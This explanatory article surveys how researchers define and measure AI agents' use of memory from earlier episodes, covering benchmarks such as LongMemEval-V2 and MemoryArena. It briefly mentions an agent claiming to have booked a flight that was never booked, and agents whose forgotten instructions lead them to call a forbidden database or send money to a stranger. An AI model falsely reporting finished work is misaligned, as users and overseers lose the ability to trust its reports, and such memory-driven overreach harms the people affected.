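# Measuring whether AI agents remember and use earlier episodes

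## Agents, episodes and the places where information can persist

Agent memory is an AI agent's ability to keep information from one task and use it in a later one. These agents run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues. Companies connect the models to browsers, files and databases and let them carry out whole tasks, from repairing software to ordering office equipment. By default, an agent starts each task with no information from earlier ones. Since about 2023, developers have been adding memory systems, which store recordings or notes of past tasks and retrieve some of them when a new task starts. Researchers have been building benchmarks (standard tests with fixed tasks and scoring) to measure how well these systems work.

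### An agent at work

Companies use the web platform ServiceNow to handle IT requests, equipment records and similar office work. Each company customises its site, so a new employee has to learn where things are. *WorkArena* (2024) is a benchmark of 33 kinds of task on this platform, and its guiding example is an IT support worker who sets up new hires. The worker opens a dashboard, finds the list of requests through a menu, filters and sorts the list, fills out forms to create user profiles, and orders laptops. A language-model agent can attempt the same work through a browser.

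In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded agents at work on such sites. One task was to find out when the warranty on a particular employee's laptop expires. At each step the harness, the software around the model, supplies the goal, a screenshot of the current page and a text outline of its buttons and fields. The model replies with one action, such as a click on a menu entry. The harness performs the action and fetches the resulting page for the next step. The warranty date is at the end of a fixed route: the Portfolios menu, the Hardware Assets list, a filter on the "Assigned to" field, and the "Warranty expiration" field. An agent new to the site may open several wrong menus before it finds this route.

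An episode is one complete attempt at a task, after which the harness clears the model's working text. The trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent observed, what it did and what the environment returned during the episode. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write it as τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, s_T), where s is the state of the environment, o an observation and a an action. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, keep only the pairs of observation and action, which suits a website whose full state the agent never sees. The trajectories that Wu and colleagues collected average 28 page states, and 52% end in success. The failures are worth keeping too, since a record of wrong menus can help the next attempt avoid them.

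Terms vary between research groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a single attempt and distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. It also points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and harness together. This matters for memory because most systems keep it in the harness.

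### Why nothing carries over by itself

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) writes the probability of an output X as P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and C is the context, the text and images the model has as input. During an episode, θ stays the same, while C grows with every page the agent sees and every action it takes, so the choice at step 20 can depend on a mistake at step 3. The harness discards C when the episode ends. The next episode starts with the same θ and a context that holds little more than the new goal, so the agent has lost what it learned about the site.

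Even within one episode, the harness provides the continuity. Anthropic describes its standard programming interface as stateless, so the harness resends the entire conversation with every request. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request. When the model produces step 20, its only record of step 19 is the transcript.

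A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. Wu and colleagues found that current models have substantial knowledge of the public version of ServiceNow. The models would not know from their weights how one company rearranged its own menus, unless the training data included that.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, formalizes learning from experience as an update U that takes a learner's weights θ, the state s it retains outside them, and experience e, and produces new weights and state: (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e). If the developer freezes the weights, this becomes (θ, s′) = U(θ, s, e), so anything the agent learns must appear as a change in the state the harness keeps.

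### Four places for information

Information from an episode can persist in the model's weights, the current context, an external store, or the environment where the agent acts.

A developer can write to the weights by training the model further on recordings of past episodes. The agent then no longer has to look up the route to the warranty date, and it may also do better on related tasks that were not in the recordings. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses the drawbacks at length. Further training uses computation and can overwrite older abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Information spread across the weights is also hard to find, date or delete, so if the company moves Hardware Assets to a different menu, the developer can't just correct a line of text.

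Information in the context takes effect at once and needs no training, but the context is short-lived and limited in size. A model accepts only so many tokens (the word fragments in which it processes text), and its performance can drop well before the limit. One set of 100 trajectories from Wu and colleagues contains about 25 million tokens, or 250,000 per episode, so a few weeks of work will not fit into the prompt. The survey separately lists a model's saved internal activations, which are closely related to the context. They are quick to reuse but tied to one model and hard to inspect.

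An external store is anything outside the model that the harness keeps between episodes, such as text files, a database or a search index. People can read it and correct or delete single entries. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare it to a shopping list, which turns a hard problem of recall into an easier one of recognition without enlarging anyone's memory. But an entry has no effect until the harness brings it into the context. As the store grows, an old entry can rank so low in the search results that the harness never retrieves it, and the agent has in practice forgotten it although the file is intact. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* raises a more basic objection, that raw traces of episodes belong in a store but durable rules that hold in every context belong in the weights or in some other part that learns. A test of whether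 last week's episode helps with today's task doesn't need to settle this dispute.

Information can also persist in the environment, which is easy to overlook. The requests an agent files on a ServiceNow site, the filters it saves and the forms it leaves half-finished all remain when the harness clears the context. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of such traces. It counts an observation as an artifact if it guarantees that some other, particular observation came earlier. For example, anyone who sees a folded page corner can be certain that the page was once flat. In the paper's experiments, simple learning agents searched a grid for a hidden goal. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward when the shortest path was marked on the ground than an agent with 64 weights did without the path. The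 agents were not told to use the path as memory. An office site usually gives weaker evidence than a folded page, since a colleague may have left the half-finished form.

Developers also deliberately use the environment to keep information between sessions. For coding projects too long for one context, VentureBeat reported, Anthropic's engineers proposed a first agent that sets up the project and a coding agent that makes a little progress in each session and leaves files for the next. The same persistence complicates evaluation. If the evaluator wipes the context and the store but doesn't reset the site, a later success may depend entirely on a row in a table. *Continual Learning Exam* includes a related warning that persistent application state keeps a workflow going without showing that the agent has become more capable.

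### The loop of a memory system

Most memory systems work on an external store and run the same loop. They write material from an episode into the store. They organise it, which means merging duplicates, replacing what is out of date and deleting what seems useless. When a new task arrives they search the store, and they return what they find as text in the model's prompt. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, condenses this into two lines, here slightly simplified:

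action = π(x, R(M, x), g)

new M = U(M, x, action, o, r)

M is the store, x the current input (say, a ServiceNow page) and g the goal. R searches the store, and π is the model's way of choosing an action. U then updates the store with the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. The agent's actions determine what goes into the store, and the store influences its next actions, so a single wrong note, such as one saying that laptops are listed under software, can mislead the agent for many episodes.

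Some systems control the loop with fixed rules, such as "summarise every ten steps". With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model itself decides what to keep in a directory of files that persists between sessions. The model requests operations (view, create, edit or delete), and the developer's software carries them out. The harness also adds a standing instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context might vanish at any moment.

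A system can store the raw record of an episode, such as the whole warranty trajectory with its screenshots, or a more condensed version. It can extract single facts, for example that hardware records have a field for the warranty date. It can save a workflow, such as the route through the menus as a list of steps. It can also save a written lesson, typically a comment on what went wrong, such as "the employee's profile page does not show equipment, go to Hardware Assets". Luo and colleagues order such material by how far it is from the original, starting with the stored trajectory, then a critique of one trajectory, then general rules from many similar trajectories. These rules should be much shorter than the trajectories themselves.

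Condensing an agent's history can lose information it needs later. Du describes a hypothetical agent that repeatedly summarises its own history over a week. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive the first summary but be lost by the third, after which the agent calls the database. Du adds that users of deployed chatbots and coding assistants have reported similar failures. Raw records preserve the instruction, but the agent's search still has to find it.

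The simplest kind of search is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software cuts the stored text into pieces and assigns each piece a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and adds the most similar pieces to the prompt. These aren't always the most useful pieces. In another example from Du, a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share almost no words with the question.

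### Why people test memory, and how the tests changed

Memory matters in practice because companies want agents to keep working for months. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that has to relearn the layout of the code every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A memory system should prevent this, but that has to be tested, because the store can also fill up with stale or irrelevant notes that make the agent worse.

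Some researchers also ask the larger question of whether agents can improve themselves through experience. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare runs with and without earlier experience. They see gains from that experience as groundwork for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its own operation to become more capable. *Continual Learning Exam* uses a stricter definition, which requires a lasting change in how the agent learns, such as a better procedure for checking its own notes. Under that definition, an agent that has only stored the route to the warranty date has gained knowledge about a task but has not recursively improved itself.

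The tests began more simply, with Gregory Kamradt's 2023 "needle in a haystack" test, which plants one sentence in a long text and checks whether a model can find it. Later benchmarks used chat histories. LoCoMo (2024) has questions about conversations between two people, which average about 16,000 tokens over 28 sessions. The first LongMemEval (2025) has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, with histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. Early in 2026 researchers turned to agent trajectories. AgentLongBench and EMemBench test recall of details from games, AMA-Bench has questions about single trajectories, and MemoryArena measures success in chains of interdependent tasks. Wu and colleagues, whose comparison of earlier benchmarks supplies these figures, then built LongMemEval-V2 to test what an agent could learn about a single customised site from hundreds of episodes.

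## What counts as usable memory of an earlier episode

Before measuring memory, an evaluator has to decide what would count as having it. A full store isn't enough, because the agent may never read it. A good result isn't enough either, because the agent might have managed without any memory. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in people and machines, describe human memory as a process that influences how people later think and act, and not merely as storage and replay. The same idea gives a workable definition for agents. An agent has usable memory of an earlier episode if all of the following hold:

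- Origin: the information came from that episode, and not from the model's weights or the current prompt.
- Persistence: the information outlasted the clearing of the context.
- Unprompted use: the agent called on it in a later episode although nobody told it to.
- Benefit: the information changed what the agent did, for the better.

An agent opened several wrong menus before it found a laptop's warranty date. A week later, someone asked it about a different employee's laptop, and it went straight to Hardware Assets. It may have remembered the route from the first episode, but the route might also have been in the model's training data or the new prompt, or the site might still have shown the page where the last episode stopped.

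### Applying the conditions

An evaluator can check whether a fact came from an earlier episode by removing the agent's memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark of tool-use tasks in which later tasks depend on facts from earlier episodes. An automated check looks for ways to get those facts without memory. Agents succeeded on none of the dependent tasks without memory and on 55% to 100% with it, depending on the set-up.

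Useful material also doesn't count as an agent's memory if it records only other people's work. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied a coding agent with three memory systems on the 500 software-repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. MemGovern supplies cards distilled from GitHub discussions and patches, so a card can help the agent without being a memory of anything it did. An audit also found overlap between the cards and the discussions and repairs behind the benchmark's own tasks. The other two systems, Mem0 and TencentDB Agent Memory, began each run with an empty store. Xu and colleagues traced all 194 of Mem0's helpful entries, and 138 of TencentDB's 143, to earlier episodes of the same run. Among the helpful entries whose source episode had a known outcome, 22% came from failed episodes.

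Persistence requires information from an earlier episode to carry over, in any form. A harness can meet this requirement by pasting the whole previous transcript into the next prompt or by keeping a single line of notes. It has to clear the context between episodes, though, because an agent that still has the old episode in its context needs no memory.

Agents can use memory with more or less prompting. Anthropic's standing instruction to check the memory directory is the same for every task, so it doesn't indicate which note matters. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the software around Mem0 searched the store using the task text and added the results to the prompt before the agent acted. MemGovern's prompt suggested a search once the agent had reproduced the bug. In all three cases, the agent still had to recognise which record applied. A quiz question such as "Which field holds the warranty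 date?" removes that step because it names what to look for.

*Keep It InMind* (2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. It pairs each indirect request with a direct question about the same fact, so the evaluator can tell a fact the system never stored from one it stored but didn't bring up. Indirect requests are difficult because the search usually runs before the model has seen the decisive memory. Suppose a user mentions a shellfish allergy in March and asks for a paella recipe in June. The request resembles old notes about cooking more than it resembles the note about the allergy. The model can recognize that paella often contains shellfish, but it can't connect that to an allergy note the search hasn't returned.

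When developers leave the decision to search to the agent, it may not search at all. One configuration of Mem0 let the agent use a store shared across all code repositories, but only if it explicitly requested that store. It never did so in 2,000 episodes. In a related study, *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) compared three agents that have memory systems with their underlying models alone. On tests of whether an agent avoids an action that went badly before, memory raised all three agents' scores, but two reached only 22 and 25 out of 100. On tests of following a learned procedure, one agent's score fell from about 51 to 27 when it had memory, possibly because retrieval interfered with carrying out the rule.

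Benefit is the hardest condition to establish. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that an agent may not use a record in its context, or may use it without doing any better. Xu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having a judge model read the trajectories. For each entry that a memory system delivered, the model assessed whether it was relevant and accurate, whether it added anything to what the agent could already see, whether the agent acted on it, and whether the action helped. To count as acting on a note, the agent had to use a specific detail that no other source supplied, explicitly credit the note, or change direction to follow it immediately after reading it. Running the tests after reading a note that recommended it was not enough by itself, since coding agents run tests anyway.

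Very little of the delivered material counted as usable memory. Across the systems, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. It acted on 714 entries in 8,000 episodes. The judge found that 421 of these helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and it could not decide about the remaining 213.

"Helped" here means the judge could point to a visible benefit in the record, such as a search that found the right function, even if the agent might have succeeded without it. Of the 383 episodes with a helpful entry, 260 were on tasks the same agent had solved in all four of its runs without memory, and 89 ended in failure. Overall success was between 72.7% and 73.4% with memory and 73.0% without it. So an agent can have usable memory of particular episodes even when its memory system doesn't measurably raise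 its success rate.

### The formal version

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, a benchmark that compares 15 memory methods, give a definition in two lines. At step t of episode e:

aₜᵉ ~ π(· | hₜ₋₁ᵉ, oₜᵉ, mₜᵉ)

mₜ₊₁ᵉ = U(mₜᵉ, oₜᵉ, aₜᵉ, yₜᵉ)

As in Du's formula, π chooses the action a and U updates the memory. This formula adds a distinction between h, the history of the current episode so far, and the memory state m, a compact representation of useful information from the past. The current observation is o, and the environment's feedback is y.

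The benchmark's two kinds of memory differ in what happens to m when episode e ends. The history h is cleared in both cases. For in-episode memory, the harness clears m too. For cross-episode memory, it updates m from the record of the finished episode and carries it into episode e + 1. Persistence therefore means that m is kept when h is cleared. Origin corresponds to the update rule, which writes only what the agent observed, did or received as feedback.

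The formula doesn't require m to help the agent. An agent can satisfy both lines even if it ignores m or is misled by it. An evaluator can add this condition by requiring better results under π(· | h, o, m) than when m is empty. The formula also only partly requires unprompted use, because the observation o can contain a direct question about the contents of m.

### Notes that nobody reads, and answers that nobody checks

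An agent that writes careful notes but never opens them acts like an agent without notes. Its notes meet only the origin and persistence requirements. *WorldMemArena* (2026) reports that this gap is common, and that systems that store most of the important material may still fail to retrieve the piece needed for a decision. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) uses one test question per memory to check each stage separately: whether the memory is still in the store, whether it is among the five entries retrieved for the question, and whether a model can answer from those five.

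A model can fail to use a note even when it receives it. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a man called Marek gives a carved wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. The system stored and retrieved this rule, and the friend in the question qualified. The model quoted the rule but still didn't give a definite answer.

A cached answer, by contrast, is usable memory. In the opening example of *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent asked to pay a friend looks up the friend's number in the contacts app, finds the matching Venmo account, sends the money, and stores the account. When the user asks for the same payment again, the agent skips the lookup. This meets all four conditions, with the saved steps as the benefit. But it is a narrow kind of memory. Wang and colleagues want cross-episode memory to keep what is reusable without directly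 reusing details that no longer apply, and one friend's payment account is a very specific detail. An evaluator who only repeats old tasks can't distinguish an agent that has learned how payments work from one that has saved a single account. Asking for a payment to a different friend would show the difference.

The same example also covers a lesson that is no longer true. If the friend's contact details change between the two requests, the agent finds a note about a nearly identical task, skips the lookup and sends the money to a stranger. The memory still meets the conditions of origin, persistence and unprompted use, but not benefit. The store hasn't changed since the note was useful, so whether a memory is usable also depends on the present environment. *When Nothing Announces the Change* also notes that a stale memory in a question-answering system produces an outdated sentence, whereas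 an agent with a stale memory may make a payment or delete files, and some of these actions can't be undone.

*Experience Rot* (2026) kept the agent's stored experience fixed, changed the environment, and measured whether the agent checked the environment before reusing that experience. Earlier studies had mostly varied the stored experience and kept the environment the same.

Search is part of the problem because an old note can match a request better than its replacement. *STALE* (2026) describes a user with old memories about Seattle and newer ones about Austin. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the memory system LightMem ranked the old Seattle memory first and the highest-ranked Austin memory tenth. Both were among the 20 memories available for the answer, which opened with advice about Seattle. On MERIT's updated facts, systems that search by similarity scored from 0.30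 to 0.95 depending on the model, while stores that revise their contents whenever new information arrives scored from 0.70 to 1.00.

Xu and colleagues' data show that staleness and harm are different properties of a memory entry. The available evidence contradicted only 3 of their 16 harmful entries. Another 5 gave advice that was irrelevant to the task, and the agent followed it anyway. Ten entries that the evidence contradicted still helped, for instance because the agent tested a wrong fix and so discovered the real cause of the bug.

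### A file left in the environment

In Wang and colleagues' notation, a file that an agent leaves in its environment is not memory, because it reaches the next episode as part of the observation o. The four conditions can count such a file as memory. If an agent writes "hardware records are under Portfolios" into a file on the site, then opens the file unasked in the next episode and saves itself a search, it is reasonable to say that the agent remembered something. Anthropic's memory directory also consists of files, and the evaluator chooses to treat that directory as m and the rest of the disk as o.

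The conditions exclude traces that help the agent without informing it, such as an order form it left half finished. The next episode is shorter because part of the work is already done, but the agent may have no information about how it got done. An evaluator who wants to count files as memory also has to check that the agent itself wrote them.

### Where one episode ends

The remaining hard case is the second session of one long task. The benchmark papers contradict each other about one benchmark of this kind, MemoryArena, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. In one of its tasks, an agent buys a set of matching products, one per session. When a session ends, the agent can no longer see what it did there, and only the memory system carries information into the next purchase.

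In their comparison of benchmarks, Wang et al. list MemoryArena as a test of in-episode memory only. He et al. say the same process "unfolds over multiple episodes or sessions". They also use "episode" inconsistently, stating that memory starts empty at the beginning of each "evaluation episode", which must mean the whole chain of purchases.

The disagreement is about what counts as a task. Wang and colleagues define an episode as one complete attempt at a task instance. If the task is to buy the whole set, the sessions are parts of one episode, but if the task is to buy a lens, each session is an episode. For one of their cross-episode tests, Wang and colleagues group 884 questions by 120 shared background texts, update the memory after each question, and reset it when the next text begins. He and colleagues use nearly the same procedure, updating the memory after each purchase and resetting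 it when the next set begins, so the handling of memory doesn't settle the question. Liang and colleagues classify agent memory by whether it lasts within a trajectory or across trajectories, which leaves open where a trajectory ends.

Counting a MemoryArena session as an episode makes more sense if the aim is to measure persistence. The harness removes the old record, and each session has its own goal and end point, such as a purchase or a complete itinerary. By contrast, in the coding projects for which Anthropic's engineers designed their two agents, a new session may pick up a half-written program, with the context cleared before any attempt was complete. Notes from the previous session then help the agent resume work, but they show little about whether it learns from finished attempts.

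In MemoryArena, the agent's memory is empty at the start of every chain, so nothing it learns while shopping for one customer can help it with the next. A high score would show that the agent keeps track of one connected piece of work, but not that it gets better at shopping.

### MemoryArena: memory as a condition of success

Most of the older benchmarks test recall by asking questions about a stored history, which doesn't show whether an agent uses what it recalls. In MERIT, when a fact had changed and the search had returned the correct new value, agents acted on that value only 55% of the time. He et al. conclude that evaluators should test remembering and acting together. Their benchmark has 701 tasks that an agent can't complete properly without information from earlier sessions. Each task has about seven subtasks, and the tasks fall into four families.

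In bundled web shopping (150 tasks), the agent buys six products in order, and each new product must be compatible with the earlier ones. For example, the instructions may state that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating wall mount and not with a low-profile one, so the agent has to know which soundbar it bought. At each step, the agent chooses among one correct item, two compatible items that have a worse price or rating, and two incompatible items.

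In group travel planning (270 tasks), one traveller has a finished itinerary and five to eight others join one at a time. Some ask to share an activity with an earlier traveller, and others define a wish by comparison. For example, one wants a breakfast that costs within 10% of another traveller's lunch on the third day and has a better rating. The agent needs the price of that lunch, $48, to work out that the breakfast must cost between $43.20 and $52.80.

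The 221 progressive web search tasks come from an existing set of 830 difficult research questions. He and colleagues ran an agent with search tools on these questions and dropped every one it answered correctly in one go, since such questions don't require memory. They split the remaining questions into steps that each add a condition, and annotators discarded any sequence of steps in which one needed information from a later one.

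The last family is formal reasoning, with 40 tasks in mathematics and 20 in physics. Researchers at senior PhD level divided long derivations from published papers into intermediate results, so answering one question may require the answers to two earlier ones. Each of these tasks took an expert 8 to 10 hours to prepare.

The case that the tasks depend on memory is weakest for the search family. A question that an agent can't answer in one go may require memory, or it may just be hard. The prompt for the final step also repeats the original question in full, and the success rate counts only that step. A better search agent could therefore ignore the earlier steps and still succeed. This wouldn't work on the travel and shopping tasks, because the final itinerary or purchase depends on choices that only the earlier sessions contain.

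The table shows the share of tasks that one agent solved with different kinds of memory, and the rates are low throughout. He and colleagues call the model GPT-5-mini in their text and GPT-5.1-mini in their results.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
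| Search by similar meaning | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% |

Stored memory helped most in web search, where the transcripts can exceed 120,000 tokens and a model given all of them does badly. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and the physics results come from only 20 tasks, so each task is worth five percentage points. Using stronger models did not greatly improve the results. With the full history in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each completed 12% of the shopping tasks and none of the travel tasks.

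He and colleagues contrast these numbers with scores on LoCoMo, the benchmark of questions about long conversations, where they say current agents are close to the maximum. They don't give LoCoMo scores for the agents they tested, so the size of the gap is unknown. Other LoCoMo results are well below the maximum. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten memory methods on LoCoMo with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and the best method answered 65% of the questions correctly. With two larger models, the best results were 68% and 72%.

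The two benchmarks also score agents differently. LoCoMo gives credit for each correct answer, while MemoryArena counts a shopping task as complete only if all six purchases are right. An agent that gets each purchase right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 53% of the tasks. At 65%, it would complete about 7.5%. Some of the drop from LoCoMo to MemoryArena would therefore appear even if the agents remembered equally well in both. MemoryArena partly corrects for this with a progress score, the average share of subtasks solved. The agent in the table's first row solved 58% of its shopping steps but completed 1% of the tasks.

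### What a failed task leaves open

Even when a failure is scored perfectly, the score doesn't show what caused it. In one of He and colleagues' shopping cases, the agent bought a wall mount that didn't fit because it relied on keyword search, which did not return the detail that its soundbar was compact. In another, the agent bought the first plausible moisturiser for $19.99 without looking at the remaining options, one of which matched better and cost $13.45. Both count as a wrong purchase, although only the first has anything to do with memory.

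He et al. examined this in two further analyses. First, they gave the agent the full history on the travel tasks, so that no information could be lost, and grouped the constraints by the length of the chain of earlier decisions each one depended on. The agent satisfied 48% of the constraints that depended on no earlier decisions and 15% of those with the longest chains. Second, they approximated a perfect memory by putting the correct results of the earlier subtasks into the prompt, with short summaries of how to proceed. Success rose by about 2 percentage points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in search and 16 in mathematics. The success rate had been 26% in mathematics and 6% or less in the others, so most attempts still failed.

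He and colleagues read this as a failure to use information that the agent has. That seems right, but it also supports the objection. If an agent fails most tasks even when given the correct notes, the success rate mostly reflects planning and reasoning, and a better memory system could improve it only a little. Whether this is still a memory failure depends on the definition. It is one under the condition of unprompted use, though a developer who builds only the store and the search could do nothing about it.

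Comparisons between memory systems are more informative than the absolute scores. He and colleagues repeated part of the study with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and measured the share of travel constraints that each plan satisfied. The agent satisfied 89% with the full history, 15% with Letta, and 12% with a version of Mem0 that stores a graph of relations. The model and the tasks were the same, so most of that loss must come from what the memory systems kept or how they presented it. None of these runs completed a travel task, so the success rate alone would not have shown the difference.

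*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) separately measures whether a robot remembers which of several choices is correct and whether it physically carries out that choice. With its full memory, the system made the right choice in all 202 task chains but completed only 74.3% of them, up from 39.1% without memory. It also completed 74.3% when the researchers supplied the right choice directly, so the remaining failures were failures of movement rather than memory. When the researchers shuffled the stored records, right choices fell to 51.5% and completed tasks to 38.6%, which confirms that the robot was using the records.

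Another approach is to sort failures by hand, as *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) does for 400 failed episodes in which GPT-5.4-mini had its full history available. Some agents acted against earlier evidence, for instance by going to an outdated location. Others had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. In one case, corrections had sent both a key chain and a credit card to the same place, and the agent failed to infer that a watch belonged there too. Still others chose correctly but forgot to open the drawer. Acting against earlier evidence was the most common error in three of the four task families, while most failures in the fourth were reasoning errors.

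*GAAMA* (2026), which presents a memory system of that name, evaluates it on MemoryArena's travel tasks. In its version of these tasks, an agent can copy 73% of the itinerary from a plan in the prompt and needs a database search for another 18%, so only about 9% could depend on memory. The evaluation therefore counts only the places that a traveller asks to share with an earlier traveller, 1,535 items in all. GAAMA recovered 48.6% of them, 7.6 percentage points more than another system, A-Mem. These results call for some caution because the developers were testing their own system. They also added the correct answer to the memory after each step, which prevents an early mistake from affecting later steps as it would in real use.

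Published MemoryArena numbers aren't always comparable across papers. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) reports that the benchmark lacks a complete scoring program for its search family, so the researchers had to write part of the calculation themselves.

### When every method scores near zero

A task can also be so hard for an agent that its scores are low whether its memory is good or bad. Psychologists call this a floor effect. Huang and colleagues ran eleven memory methods and MemoryArena's own keyword search on the travel tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Even with partial credit for each satisfied constraint, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%. On LoCoMo, the same model had scored between 31% and 65% depending on the method, so the methods do differ, but the travel tasks were too hard to show it.

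Claude Sonnet 4.6's 89% suggests that the low scores come from the small agent rather than the tasks. But the two studies weren't identical. Huang and colleagues limited the memory text to 20,000 characters on the travel tasks, so even their "full context" method, which scored 3.5%, may have left out part of the history. Their mathematics results spread more widely, from 0 to 9 of 40 tasks solved, but they treat the ranking as descriptive because there were so few tasks.

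This makes task success an awkward measure of memory built for small, cheap models. These models may score zero whether or not the memory works, and only a test with a stronger agent could show the difference.

### The case for asking directly

Wu and colleagues object that MemoryArena measures memory only indirectly. In their own benchmark, the memory system returns evidence for a question and a fixed reader model answers from that evidence, so a poor planner or browser agent can't lower the score. A question can also target a single piece of knowledge, whereas a failed itinerary could have gone wrong in any of 30 slots.

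*Personalize-then-Store* also argues that a question whose answer depends on a stored fact is a fair stand-in for any task that needs the fact, because the agent must retrieve the fact before it can do the task correctly. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) supports this with results from a small language model. With no memory, the model answered none of 300 questions. With a memory of limited size, it received the needed fact for 47.3% of the questions and answered 36.3% of all 300 correctly. When the model received the fact, its accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 74.7% under every condition tested, so the share of correct answers was roughly proportional to the share of facts retrieved. In about five out of six failures, the model had never received the fact. Where this pattern holds, an evaluator can learn most of what there is to know by measuring retrieval alone.

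But the experiment tested answers to short questions, and the constant may not carry over to agents that act. MERIT's 55% is one sign that it may not, and Xu and colleagues found that their coding agent did not use most of the relevant entries it received. An agent must recover a fact to use it, so a wrong answer to a direct question is strong evidence that the memory would also fail in a task. A right answer is weaker evidence that the memory would succeed, because the agent did not have to decide what to look up. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this problem in one group of questions, each consisting of a message and a screenshot from an inexperienced worker, with no mention of the fact that would help.

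## Five abilities of an experienced colleague: LongMemEval-V2

LongMemEval-V2, which Wu and colleagues released in May 2026, tests memory with direct questions. Its standard is a colleague who has long used a company's websites and can tell a newcomer where things are, what happens after a click and which mistakes to avoid. A memory system receives recordings of up to 500 episodes, and 451 questions test whether it can supply what such a colleague would know. The recordings come from four customised sites: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a ServiceNow site.

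### The five abilities

Static state recall is knowledge of what the pages contain, such as their layouts, fields and buttons. One question asks which fields are mandatory in the forum's form for new posts (Title and Forum). Another asks which button appears at the top right of ServiceNow's incident form but not its change request form (Resolve). To answer this second question, a system may have to combine evidence from two episodes.

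Dynamic state tracking is knowledge of what actions do. In one question, a customer browsing a shop category narrows the list to a price range. Two new links appear after the selected range, and the correct answer is their names, Remove This Item and Clear All. A record of the page before the click would not contain them.

Despite the word "dynamic", these questions don't test whether a system replaces outdated facts. Each haystack, the full set of trajectories that a memory system receives, is shuffled, so the system can't tell an old fact from a new one by its position. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the problem that *STALE* studied, in which an old note ranks above its replacement.

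Workflow knowledge covers the steps of recurring tasks. In one question, a customer wants to see their oldest orders. The page reads "Items 1 to 10 of 37 total", and the choices for the first click are 2, 3, 4, Next and Last. The right answer is 4, because 37 orders at ten per page take up four pages and the oldest orders come last. One memory system found this in a note it had written about an earlier episode, in which an agent looked up a customer's first purchase.

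Environment gotchas are local traps that repeatedly cause failures. In an invented example, a new employee sends a screenshot of an empty equipment list and asks where the laptops went. An experienced colleague would know that the site keeps the last filter switched on. The employee's message doesn't mention filters, so the memory system has to connect the empty list to the saved filter.

Premise awareness means noticing that a question assumes something that is true elsewhere but false on this site. For example, someone might ask what happens after pressing Resolve on the change-request form. That form has no Resolve button, and a good agent says so. Wu and colleagues pair premise questions with ordinary questions about the same material, which makes it easier to find the recordings that contradict the false assumption.

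### Recording the episodes

Wu and colleagues collected 1,540 trajectories. Of these, 599 come from the shop, its administration pages and the forum, all taken from WebArena, an earlier benchmark of web tasks. The other 941 come from the ServiceNow tasks of WorkArena and its extension WorkArena++. Wu and colleagues left out WebArena's encyclopedia, map and code-hosting sites because these had fewer customisations for an agent to learn.

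OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced 73% of the trajectories and GPT-5.2 another 23%. For the remaining 4%, mainly the hardest WorkArena++ tasks, OpenAI's coding agent Codex chose the browser actions. Wu and colleagues wanted one success and one failure for each task, but many tasks have only one or the other because repeated attempts were expensive. They did not use the public WebArena recordings as their main source because some lacked screenshots and many came from specialised agents that finished in very few steps.

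Wu and colleagues also edited the task goals. The original goal of the warranty task listed every step of the route, so a memory system could have answered a workflow question by copying it. The edited goal is only to find the warranty date of that employee's laptop. They made the same kind of change to the other detailed ServiceNow goals and removed copies of the original text from the recorded pages.

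This closes a loophole but doesn't change what the agents did. The recorded pages contained the original goals, so the agents seem to have been able to see the directions as they worked. The recordings may therefore show more direct routes and fewer wrong turns than a newcomer's real experience would.

### Writing questions and finding the evidence

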